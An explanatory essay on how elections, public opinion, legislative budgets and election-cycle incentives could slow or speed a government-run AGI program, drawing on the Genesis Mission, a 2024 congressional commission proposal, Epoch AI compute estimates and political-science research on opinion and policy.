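# How elections, public opinion and democratic oversight would affect the pace of a government AGI project

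## What a state AGI program is and how voters could affect its pace

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies do most of the work towards it, but a government could pursue it too. A state AGI program is an effort to build AGI that a government owns, commands or directs through contracts. As of December 2026, no democracy has announced one, though Americans in and out of office have proposed several.

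In a democracy, such a program would answer, at least formally, to people whom voters can remove from office. Some observers expect voters to slow it down for that reason. Others think the election calendar would speed it up, and still others doubt that elections would make much difference. Much of the disagreement is about how much public opinion would affect how the program is run.

### Forms a program could take

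Under full nationalization, the government takes over the AI companies, including their staff, chips and models. In a government-directed consortium, the companies keep their owners but pool their computing power and researchers under a plan that officials set. The government can also pay private firms under large contracts to build what it specifies, or hold shares that carry votes and board seats. Shares that only pay dividends give the government no say over what a company trains, so voters cannot use them to speed up or slow down the work.

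"Pace" can also mean two things, the pace of development and the pace of deployment. The pace of development is how fast more capable systems get built, which depends on chips, electricity and research. The pace of deployment is how soon anyone puts those systems to use, including the time spent on safety testing. A leader can speed up one while slowing the other. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public*, that by June 2026 President Trump had signed an executive order establishing national security reviews of advanced AI systems before their public release. Such a review can delay deployment without slowing development, since a lab can train its next model while officials examine the last one.

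### From opinion to pace

A majority may prefer slower AI, but that preference affects how people vote only if the issue is salient, meaning that it matters enough to them to compete with prices, jobs or immigration. If someone wants slower AI but votes based on the cost of groceries, their vote doesn't reflect their view on AI.

Leaders act on the votes they expect, so public opinion can affect a program years before an election. It may have no effect if the leader misreads the public or is not running again. A leader who feels the pressure must turn it into a decision that changes the project's work, such as a budget request, an order that gives the project first call on chips, or a rule that a model must pass certain tests. Project managers then need time to turn the money and orders into training runs and tests. Power plants and data centers that one administration approves may start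 operating under the next.

The legislature influences the program mainly through its budget. It can refuse money, provide more than requested, or attach conditions. It can also pass laws and summon officials to hearings. Its members judge public opinion for themselves and face voters on their own schedule, so they may push in a different direction from the executive.

Secrecy can keep voters from influencing an AGI program. They cannot form a view about a program they have never heard of, or reward or punish a leader for results that officials have classified. Legislators without clearance may also vote money for a purpose they do not know, as most of Congress did for the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The Apollo moon program was similar in size but run in the open. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and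 AI officer, compared the two as models for an AGI program in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) and preferred Apollo. They argue that nothing would feed public suspicion of AI more than secret, military, centralized development, and that lost trust usually leads to over-regulation and poor adoption. Their example is American nuclear power, which they say caused 11 deaths in 70 years but still lost public support because of its association with weapons and its invisible hazard. If they are right, a government that hides an AGI program from voters only delays their influence, and may face a more hostile public when it deploys the technology.

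### The 2024 recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member body that Congress created in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China, made the nearest thing to an official proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, along with matching funding. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which marks a program as one of the highest national priority, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. All twelve members voted for the report, but they voted on the whole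 document, with its 32 recommendations, rather than on the AGI item alone.

Their definition of AGI is more demanding than the usual one. It begins with systems as good as people in every cognitive domain and ends with systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second is a different target, and a program bound to it would probably run longer and span more elections.

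Two commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, gave their reasons in an interview with Axios. Kuiken thought it critical for the United States to move first, and envisioned contracts with AI companies, modeled on Apollo and the Manhattan Project. He had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Schriver worried less about light regulation than about complacency while China surged ahead. This argument for acting under uncertainty has some force, but it would apply equally well whatever China was doing, which weakens the case for spending on this scale. When Axios asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken granted that there were risks to confront and said he would rather the American government have the capability than the Chinese government. His answer leaves open how fast anyone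 can build AGI safely.

The contracting proposal would affect how public opinion influences the program's pace. If Congress committed several years of money at once, it would have fewer occasions to reconsider, and a new majority could inherit contracts that would be expensive to cancel.

### The Genesis Mission

The program the American government has actually started is one of AI for science. Trump signed the order for it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), on November 24, 2025, and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, is to build a shared platform that joins their supercomputers to federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents that test hypotheses, and automated laboratories. The order also required the energy secretary to list at least 20 challenges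 for the platform, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

The order gave the secretary 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" for at least one of the challenges, subject to available appropriations. An honest attempt would satisfy that requirement, and a shortage of money would excuse not making one. People sometimes mistakenly cite the deadline as a commitment to deliver a finished system.

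In December 2025 the Energy Department announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). By July 2026 the White House was counting more than $5 billion in federal commitments across more than 15 agencies (Smith, 2026, *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*). The American Institute of Physics reported that a summit that month brought over $250 million from the Energy Department's budget for research awards and over $800 million from partners. Some of the partners' share may be in kind, since Google's part was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models.

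The projects span nuclear weapons, scientific research and AI models. The NNSA, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, used AI and 3D printing to greatly shorten the time from design to flight testing for a test vehicle called Aires Tide (NNSA, 2026). A $1 billion partnership with Japan covers fields including automated laboratories, fusion and particle physics (Potomac Officers Club). In August 2026 the department asked researchers and companies for ideas on a set of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*).

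None of this amounts to an AGI program. Genesis applies AI to physics, materials and medicine, and its managers will judge it by scientific results. An AGI program would spend its money on making one system more capable at every kind of task, and its managers would judge it by how capable that system became. The funding is also small compared with the Manhattan Project, whose peak spending would be equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in a single year, it would be about 4% of that.

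Genesis could move closer to a state AGI program, though. The order also promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development", the platform is meant to support large-scale model training, and the open-weight initiative involves the department in building models. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race for "Super Intelligence" and calls Genesis the nation's flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative. A future administration that wanted a state AGI program might well start with these laboratories and contracts.

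Genesis is useful here mainly as a current example of the budget step. Trump launched it by signing an order, but a year later its director, Darío Gil, was still asking for money. He had been making the case to Congress for months, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). In June he had said the mission needed two things to outlast political difficulties, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026): more appropriations for research and a bipartisan law establishing the program in statute. Gil disputes reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis. If they were true, they would show the executive funding a favored project without waiting for Congress, which should worry anyone relying on Congress to slow such a program. The order requires reports to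 the president but doesn't mention reporting to Congress.

### The 2026 argument over public ownership

The commissioners wanted to win a race, but the proposals of 2026 grew out of distrust of the companies. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in the New York Times that the government levy a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and put the shares in a public fund. The money would go to the public, at first as direct payments. The control rights matter more for pace. Sanders wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that voting shares and equal representation on each board would let the government block decisions that hurt citizens and push for ones that help them. With half the votes, the government could more easily stop a training run than order one, so the plan seems more likely to slow AI development than to speed it up. Sanders introduced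 the bill later that month, but Fortune (2026) judged it unlikely to become law.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Sanders in a meeting that he too wanted the public to hold equity, though not half, and Trump spoke warmly of a partnership with the American public, Cappelletti and Kim reported. Altman had also mused that it might be better "if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. In August the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argued that the labs' founders had promised to protect AI from corporate incentives and then gave in to those incentives.

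The journalist Spencer Ackerman attached no such condition. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on the news site Zeteo on October 30, 2026, four days before the midterm elections, Ackerman (2026) argued that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. He cited AI researchers who expect a serious chance of human extinction, and said the public cannot see into the labs to judge whether they are right. When some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied in a repost, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should get nothing. He suggested that the government could take the companies using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Ackerman says he wants the American left to get comfortable with taking industries from their owners, so the column is more an attempt to shift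 opinion, the first link in the chain, than a plan for running a laboratory.

The objections came from people who want less government in AI altogether. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, which is outright ownership, and a "soft" kind made of equity stakes and profit-sharing. In his view, markets show which ideas work, whereas under public ownership officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He expects the field to stagnate as a result, and would deal with the risks through broad taxes or general regulation instead. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, warned that government control could lead to a "CCP-style social credit system",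 with officials using AI for censorship and surveillance, according to ANI's *David Sacks Warns Govt AI Control Risks 'CCP-Style' System* (2026). Sacks's worry about power would apply however fast a state program ran, but Thierer's objection is partly about speed and conflicts with the one serious attempt to estimate how much time a national project could save.

### How much time a national project could gain

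That attempt came in July 2025 from the research group Epoch AI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) asked how large a training run a project started by the American government could carry out by the end of 2027. Their hypothetical project would pool private computing resources and receive a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

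Berg and Ho estimate that the project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and reach that scale about two years ahead of the existing trend. They base this on two calculations. The first assumes that the project spends the same share of GDP as NASA did at the peak of Apollo, 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year today. It does so for three years, with four-fifths going on hardware, and each year a dollar buys 30% more computing than the year before. If the chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, in a low-precision format that doubles the rate, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second calculation extrapolates the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to the equivalent of 27 million of its H100 chips, which gives about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

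About half of it needs no Apollo-sized budget. Pooling the country's AI chips under one organization would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. Epoch's earlier work had considered growth of about fourfold a year, so pooling alone would provide roughly a year's growth. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use, but developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to move the project up the queue.

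Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier triggers for such a project, could cut off the chips, and that heavy buying would push up prices. Very large training runs also need a series of smaller experiments first, which money does little to speed up. Their end-of-2027 date no longer holds, because a project that began now could not fit in three years of spending by then. Only the estimated gain of a year or two is still useful, and only if ownership of the chips is about as spread out as it was in 2025.

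More computing power also does not automatically make AI more capable, which is where Thierer's objection applies. Pooling helps if progress depends mostly on the size of the largest training run, but a merger could lose more than it gains if progress depends on rival labs trying different ideas. Berg and Ho count chips and power, so their method cannot show which is the case.

The paper assumes ample investment and political support, which is its most important assumption for the question of voters. It states this near the start and does not revisit it. It estimates that a project could gain one to two years if nobody in Congress or the electorate got in its way. That gain is no longer than one term in the House of Representatives, and a project that lost that much time to a budget fight or a change of government would be no faster than the companies it replaced.

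## The case that voters would slow it

Some people expect voters and their representatives to slow a government AGI project. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want caution with advanced AI. A company can disregard them as long as its customers and investors are content, but a government's leaders need their votes to stay in office.

On this view, ownership would matter even if officials were no wiser than executives. Private labs can carry on until voters who want slower AI get a law passed. A government project would need the legislature to keep funding it, so the people who want it to continue would have to keep persuading legislators. Voters could then decide the pace of AI through their ordinary choice of representatives.

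### Whether to build it at all

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alex Pascal, a former domestic policy adviser in the Biden White House, think that in a democracy the public should decide whether to pursue AGI before anyone decides how fast to build it. Most debate about AI concerns guardrails, the rules that limit harm from a technology someone has already decided to build. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) ask for a "democratic greenlight" first, because they think AGI could disrupt economies and politics more than any earlier invention. At present a few people at a few companies decide whether to pursue it, which they call "self-evidently undemocratic".

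Lazar and Pascal doubt that better corporate governance would solve this. A board of directors cannot represent everyone whose life AGI would change. A company that consults the public still chooses the questions, and once investors have committed tens of billions of dollars, they will set the agenda. Lazar and Pascal cite the example of OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he was back within days.

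People who expect voters to slow AGI argue that it is not inevitable, since societies have slowed or stopped human cloning. But cloning was easier to give up, because no government expected it to bring a military advantage or rapid economic growth.

Lazar and Pascal also argue that voters should hesitate over an AGI even if engineers could control it. A system better than most people at every cognitive task would probably be better at governing too, and officials would be tempted to let it make rules, then set priorities. Decades of research on automation have found that people supervise automated systems badly. A democracy could therefore gradually give up its power for convenience, even if no machine turned against it.

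Lazar and Pascal's argument is about who should decide, and it leads to slower AI only if the public, once asked, wants slower AI. They do not predict that the public would say no. If it said yes, they would want a publicly funded developer, an AI "public option", to work alongside the private ones. That would add a competitor and leave the companies running.

### How votes would reach the program

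*Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) describes a theory of why leaders act on the votes they expect. If politicians want to stay in office and voters remove them when times are bad, politicians have a reason to work out in advance what will please or anger people by election day. A president who expected to lose votes over a botched release might order another two months of testing, even if no voter had heard of the test. Voters only have to compare their lives now with their lives before, so the theory works poorly for dangers that have not yet materialized. If voters judge results, a leader loses no votes over a risky program that has gone well so far, unless people are already worried about the risk.

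Competition between parties could have the same effect. If voters are lined up by how fast they want AI to go and one party stands near the fast end, the other can take a slightly slower position and win everyone who wants to go slower still. The first party then has to move toward its rival to compete, and both end up near the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other. The economist Harold Hotelling worked out this logic in 1929, and Anthony Downs extended it in 1957. If the median voter wants caution, both parties should offer it.

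Real elections involve many issues at once, so a stable winning position may not exist. Page and Shapiro point out that voters choose between whole packages of policies, which gives people more influence over the issues they care about most. A worried minority, or one that badly wanted AGI soon, could therefore have more influence than a mildly cautious majority.

The third mechanism comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players, the people or bodies that must all agree before policy can change. Each accepts only changes it prefers to the status quo, so a change can pass only if all of them prefer it. Adding a veto player can narrow the range of changes that could pass, but cannot widen it.

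Suppose a program's speed runs from 0 to 10. The Senate wants 5, the president wants 9, and each prefers whatever speed is closest to its own choice. If the program starts at 2, the Senate will agree to anything up to 8. But if the House must also agree and wants 3, it will accept nothing above 4, so the president can raise the speed only to 4. A company's chief executive doesn't face this sequence of approvals, and moving AGI development into government would introduce it.

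### Slowing down with a rival in the race

Voters might want caution and still elect leaders who feel it is too risky. Those leaders could argue that if the United States paused and China did not, China would win the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that a moratorium can nonetheless be in a state's own interest. They model a race to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every economically relevant field, so the stakes are higher than for AGI as usually defined.

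Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If control fails, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1. A pausing state takes every precaution (s = 1). A racing state has s = 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. Racing raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology.

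If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply when

C ≥ W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)q / (1 − s) − 1, where B = (1 − s)/σ

and q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1, q = 0.5) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. Each state will then match the other's pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A second formula covers a rival that keeps racing, and there the threshold is about 8.9.

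These thresholds separate what Roussel and colleagues call worlds. Below 1.6, both states race, even if they expect the race to end badly ("Preemption"). Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony"). In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, so diplomacy decides the outcome ("Trust"). When one state is well ahead, there is also a narrow range in which the leader pauses and the other races to catch up ("Subversion"). A smaller prize makes pausing easier. With W at 0.7, the lower threshold for equal rivals drops from 1.6 to about 0.8.

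Voters can influence C, which is how bad a government believes a loss of control would be. If public alarm raises C far enough, the government will see caution as in the national interest, and its leader will no longer have to choose between that interest and the voters. According to the paper, a leader who did not trust China would have to believe that catastrophe was almost nine times as bad as victory was good before choosing caution.

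Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium is still limited, but think it is growing. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the next month. They also point to the AI safety institutes that several governments then founded. These are signs of concern, but none paused AI development, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter and later called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

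The model also treats each state as a single rational actor. Roussel and colleagues name this as a limitation, because a ruling party facing a four-year presidential cycle is also competing to keep power and may make short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest. Elections could therefore make the government share the public's alarm or distract the government from it, and the model can't be used to predict which.

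### Evidence that opinion moves policy

All of this assumes that governments respond to what the public wants. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983), the classic American study, compared changes in survey answers with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. Page and Shapiro later reported that when policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance alone. The match was better when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They judged that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but warned against concluding that American government is responsive in all cases. Later studies that took account of the wealthy and business groups found that average citizens had far less influence.

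Leaders can anticipate public opinion only if it is stable, and Page and Shapiro found it more stable than people tend to assume. Of 1,128 survey questions that pollsters had asked more than once, 58% showed changes of less than 6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from sampling error. When opinion did move, the change usually had an understandable cause, such as a war, a recession or the testimony of experts on television. Recessions reduced support for spending on the space program. A recession might likewise reduce support for an expensive AGI program, even among voters with no particular fear of AI.

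Historical comparisons of this kind cannot fully rule out that politicians persuaded the public first. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, avoided this problem by specifying public opinion in a hypothetical scenario. In 2015 they asked current and former members of the Israeli parliament to imagine that armed men had come through a tunnel from Lebanon to take hostages, and that some had escaped back across the border. The security establishment was split over whether to strike their bases. Half of the experiment randomly varied only public opinion. Some legislators read that more than 75% of voters favored a strike, with demonstrations in support, and others read that more than 75% opposed it.

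Legislators were more willing to use force when they read that the public favored it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied the public. The researchers assigned the polls at random, so the legislators could not have shaped them. But the sample was small. According to the paper's *Supplementary Information*, the researchers had contact details for 288 current and former members, and 87 replied. Only about 21 of those (24%) were sitting legislators. Left-wing parties were overrepresented, and religious and Arab parties were underrepresented.

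A leader deciding how fast to train a model would rarely know so clearly what the public wanted. In the imaginary crisis, an overwhelming majority agreed, the media covered the issue heavily and citizens wrote letters. The crisis also called for a kind of decision that Israeli politicians know well. The effect ran in both directions, though. Legislators were more willing to order a strike when the public wanted one, so a public afraid of losing to China could presumably make politicians more willing to hurry.

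In a second set of experiments, Tomz and colleagues asked voters in Israel and the United States to choose between invented parties or candidates whose features varied at random. Voters cared about security policy as much as economic or religious policy, and far more than a leader's gender, race or experience. This supports a different route from opinion to policy, in which voters replace leaders instead of pressuring them to change their minds.

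Voters may slow a program more by electing cautious representatives than by pressuring those already in office. Matsusaka (2024) distinguishes selection, in which voters elect like-minded representatives, from accountability, in which representatives follow their constituents to win re-election. The published version of the study, *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025), found that legislators voted with their own ideology 72% of the time when it conflicted with what citizens wanted. Ideology was by far the most important factor in whether votes matched the public's wishes. If the same holds for AI, a cautious electorate would slow a program mainly by electing cautious people. It would have to wait for an election, whereas legislators who anticipate voters' reactions could act at once.

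### When the public has had enough

The political scientists Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien compare the public to a thermostat. People have some preferred level of policy, P*, and when pollsters ask whether the government should do more or less, the answer reflects the gap between that level and the actual one, P:

R = P* − P

Suppose voters want a program to have $50 billion a year and it has $40 billion. They will ask for more. If the government raises it to $70 billion, the same voters will ask for less, though their preferred level, P*, has not changed. Politicians who follow these signals will keep moving spending toward P*. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien tested this idea in the United States, Britain and Canada. They found that governments adjusted spending to public preferences, and that the public adjusted its preferences to what governments had done. The response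 was stronger on issues that people thought important.

If voters behave like a thermostat, resistance to a state AGI program would grow as the work sped up, which supports the case that they would slow it. But the resistance would fade once the government slowed down. Someone who tells a pollster today that AI is moving too fast is judging the present pace, and might be satisfied with a modest delay. Such voters would keep a program near the speed they preferred, and would push for faster work if it fell well below that.

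The thermostatic response also depends on voters knowing which way policy is heading. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien explained that television and newspaper coverage tells people this, and that the public as a whole responds, including those who follow politics less closely. Coverage can inform people well about defense or welfare budgets. This would be harder with an AGI program, because models could improve rapidly even on a fixed budget, and officials might not disclose how capable the latest one was.

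### How well the evidence fits an AGI program

Nearly all of this research concerns open and familiar policies. The sociologist Paul Burstein suggests in Faculti's *The Influence of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2022) that scholars have learned most of what they know about policymaking from a small, unrepresentative sample of issues. Pollsters tend to ask about issues already in the news, which are also the ones on which politicians have most reason to listen to the public. An AGI program might become one of these issues, but until it did, the two-thirds figure would probably overstate the public's influence on it. Page and Shapiro thought that governments sometimes get away with unpopular policies by keeping them out of public view.

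Most of the people running a government AGI program would be appointed officials, scientists and contractors. They would not face voters, and would feel public pressure only when a politician passed it on. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, notes that most studies of opinion and foreign policy look at elected politicians and overlook the unelected officials who formulate policy.

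Opinion and policy can also move together because the same event changes both. Peace Science Digest describes a study which found that a clear threat produced public support and military action independently of each other in the campaign against the Islamic State. A Chinese breakthrough in AI might similarly lead the public to want a faster program and the government to start one, without either influencing the other. In such a crisis, voters might no longer have the preference for caution that the whole case relies on.

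A more serious difficulty is that public opinion may act too slowly. Page and Shapiro found that opinion shifts of 20 points or more usually took many years. Thermostatic corrections also take time, because the public has to notice what the government has done and the next budget has to reflect the public's reaction. Berg and Ho's hypothetical project spent its money over three years. If the public turned against such a project in its second year, it might get its way only after the decisive training run.

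Veto players are the least reliable of the three mechanisms, because they protect whatever is already under way. In the earlier example, the House wants a speed of 3, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 9, so a program running at 2 can speed up only slightly. If the program is already running at 8, both chambers would like to slow it, but the president vetoes any cut, and it continues at 8 unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override. A president may also be able to start a program alone, as Trump did with the Genesis Mission, before the other players have a chance to object.

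The effect of political deadlock therefore depends largely on how the program is funded. If it needs new money every year, deadlock threatens to stop it, and every body that must approve the budget gains some power to slow it down. Congress often avoids a lapse by extending the previous year's funding, usually without allowing new projects. That would keep an existing program running but could hold it back if it needed several times more computing power each year. Under the multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China commission recommended, work would continue through a deadlock at the speed already agreed. Voters who wanted a slower program would then need a new law, much as they do with private labs today.

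## The case that elections would speed it up

Elections also give leaders a deadline. The leader of a government that ran an AGI program would want results that people could see before they voted, such as a tutor for every schoolchild or a new cancer drug. Safety testing is harder to campaign on because, if it works, it prevents accidents that voters never see. If a leader skips it, the harm may come only years later, under a successor who will get much of the blame. Six more months of testing could therefore delay the launch until after the election, and possibly make the leader lose, while the next government benefited from the testing.

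People who think elections would speed up the project agree that leaders act on the votes they expect. But they think votes depend more on what a government has visibly delivered than on what people tell pollsters about AI in general. Companies also hurry, to please investors and beat rivals, but moving the work into government would add a deadline that chief executives don't face, a fixed date when the public can vote leaders out.

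The theory comes from research on inflation, budgets and war. Nobody has been able to test it on an AGI program.

### Why the last year counts most

In 1975, the economist William Nordhaus published the founding model of the political business cycle, in which a government steers the economy to suit the election calendar. He restated the model in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (1989). In that version, voters judge a government by the economy it has delivered and do not try to predict the next few years. The government picks whatever policies will win it the most votes at the next election. It can reduce unemployment now, but doing so raises inflation both now and later.

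Just after an election, being unpopular does such a government little harm, so it fights inflation. As the next election approaches, it stimulates the economy, which creates jobs quickly but causes part of the inflation only after the vote. The winner then repeats the cycle. Because voters never consider the later harm when they vote, the country ends up with persistently high inflation.

Voters in the model also forget at a constant rate, according to *Hyperbolic Memory Discounting and the Political Business Cycle* (2015). If they forget 30% a year, for example, a success in the fourth year of a term counts in full, while the same success in the first year counts about a third as much (0.7³). Psychologists have found that recent memories fade faster than old ones, which would make a success in the last few months before an election even more valuable.

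In an AGI program, the launch would correspond to the new jobs, and accidents or misuse to the inflation. A leader would do the slow, unrewarding work early in the term and launch late in it. This is mostly a theory about timing, though, and elections could also delay a launch. If a model were ready in the first year, a leader might hold it back until the election was close enough that voters would be likely to remember the launch.

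The same short horizon could also slow development. Leaders gain no more votes today from a power plant that opens in six years than from a safety test, and they gain fewer from research that might produce results in ten years. Leaders who cared only about the next election would rush to release the models they had and neglect later ones. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect faster deployment near elections than faster development.

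Critics of Nordhaus's model objected that well-informed voters would recognize the manipulation, so leaders would not attempt it. Nordhaus himself thought it "most unlikely" that any clear pattern would emerge across so many kinds of institutions and voters, and he expected such patterns to fade as voters learned about them. He also thought politicians care about more than winning. If a party has firm views on AI, the program's speed may change when that party takes office and then stay much the same through later elections.

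### Launching to show competence

Leaders may have a reason to hurry even if voters are not forgetful or easily fooled. Rogoff and Sibert's *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles* (1988) showed that a policy cycle around elections can arise just because the government knows something before the public does. Rogoff's *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (1990) applied the idea to the choice between kinds of spending.

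In Rogoff's model, leaders differ in competence, and they know their own competence before voters do. Voters see taxes and everyday public services immediately but see public investment only later. A competent leader gets more out of the same money and so gives up less when shifting it from investment to visible services. Before an election, this leader raises visible spending so far that an incompetent one would have to give up too much to match it. Voters correctly conclude that the leader is competent, but the country gets too little investment.

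In an AGI program, the launch would be the visible service and safety work would be the investment. A leader with a well-run laboratory could launch before the election and still leave some time for testing, while a leader with a badly run one could launch that early only at great risk. An early launch would impress voters because less capable leaders would find it hard to imitate, so even a capable leader would cut testing short to achieve one. A leader with a hopeless laboratory would have no reason to attempt an early launch and might as well test properly. Rogoff and Sibert similarly found that incumbents distort policy least when their private information is extremely good or extremely bad.

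Their example of something a government knows before its voters do is how well it is handling national defense. An AGI program is similar, since officials may classify its results. But a launch has to be public to work as a signal, so this reason to hurry disappears if the whole program is secret. The theory also works only if leaders know how good their own programs are. Nordhaus joked that politicians are often the last to discover their own incompetence, and with AGI even the engineers may be unsure how safe a system is. A leader who wrongly believed the laboratory was excellent would send the same signal as one who was right.

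### Leaders with little to lose

A leader who expects to lose has a stronger motive to take risks. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, studied this motive in decisions about war, where a head of state usually knows far more than the public. Voters who cannot tell whether a war was a sensible risk can still see whether the country won, so they can threaten to remove a leader who loses. This threat discourages recklessness before a war but encourages it once the war is going badly. A leader who will lose office for admitting defeat risks little more by fighting on, and even a small chance of victory might save the job, while the country suffers the harm from the extra fighting.

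A president who was behind in the polls might treat an unproven AI system in the same way. A successful launch might change the result, and the president was probably going to lose anyway if it failed. This gamble is possible only if a system is nearly ready in the months before a vote, which may not happen often. A president with a comfortable lead would have reason to hold off, because a failed launch is one of the few things that could still lose them the election.

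Some leaders cannot run again, such as President Trump, whose second term ends in January 2029. In Rogoff's framework, which *Reelection or term limits?* uses to study term limits, such a leader has no need to impress voters and so no reason to distort policy. But leaders also care about how history will remember them. A president who wants to be known for building AGI would have to launch it before the successor's inauguration, rather than before election day. The president's party will also want an achievement to campaign on as it tries to keep the office.

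Concern for legacy could also make the same leader more careful. If a rushed launch led to a disaster in 2031, historians would probably trace it to the administration that rushed, even if voters no longer did. Concern for legacy speeds up a program only if the leader expects to keep the credit for the launch and expects someone else to be blamed for any later harm.

### What voters reward after a disaster

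The best-known attempt to measure whether voters neglect prevention concerns floods, storms and fires. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched votes to federal spending across the 3,141 US counties, excluding Alaska's, in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there in the three years before the vote. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so a county that always voted Republican or always flooded would not distort the result.

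Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year cycle. Including later cycles, and assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, they put the benefit at about $15. These are averages, and since governments presumably fund the most urgent projects first, an additional dollar would prevent less damage. Each year between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

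People who expect a hurried AGI program have a similar incentive in mind. Safety testing resembles the levee, in that a leader who pays for it gets no thanks. But the study supports only part of the theory. Spending in the year before an election affected votes about as much as spending over the whole three years, so voters did not seem to forget the way Nordhaus assumed. They also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which suggests that confusion over which president deserved the credit was not the main problem.

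A bigger problem for the theory is that voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Money for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes. A scientific milestone reached by a laboratory's model would benefit people collectively, if at all, so announcing it might help a president as little as clearing debris did. A free AI service for every household, or a payment from the program's profits, would be more like the relief that won votes. Elections may therefore push a program towards products that people can use at home, which are not always the most powerful ones.

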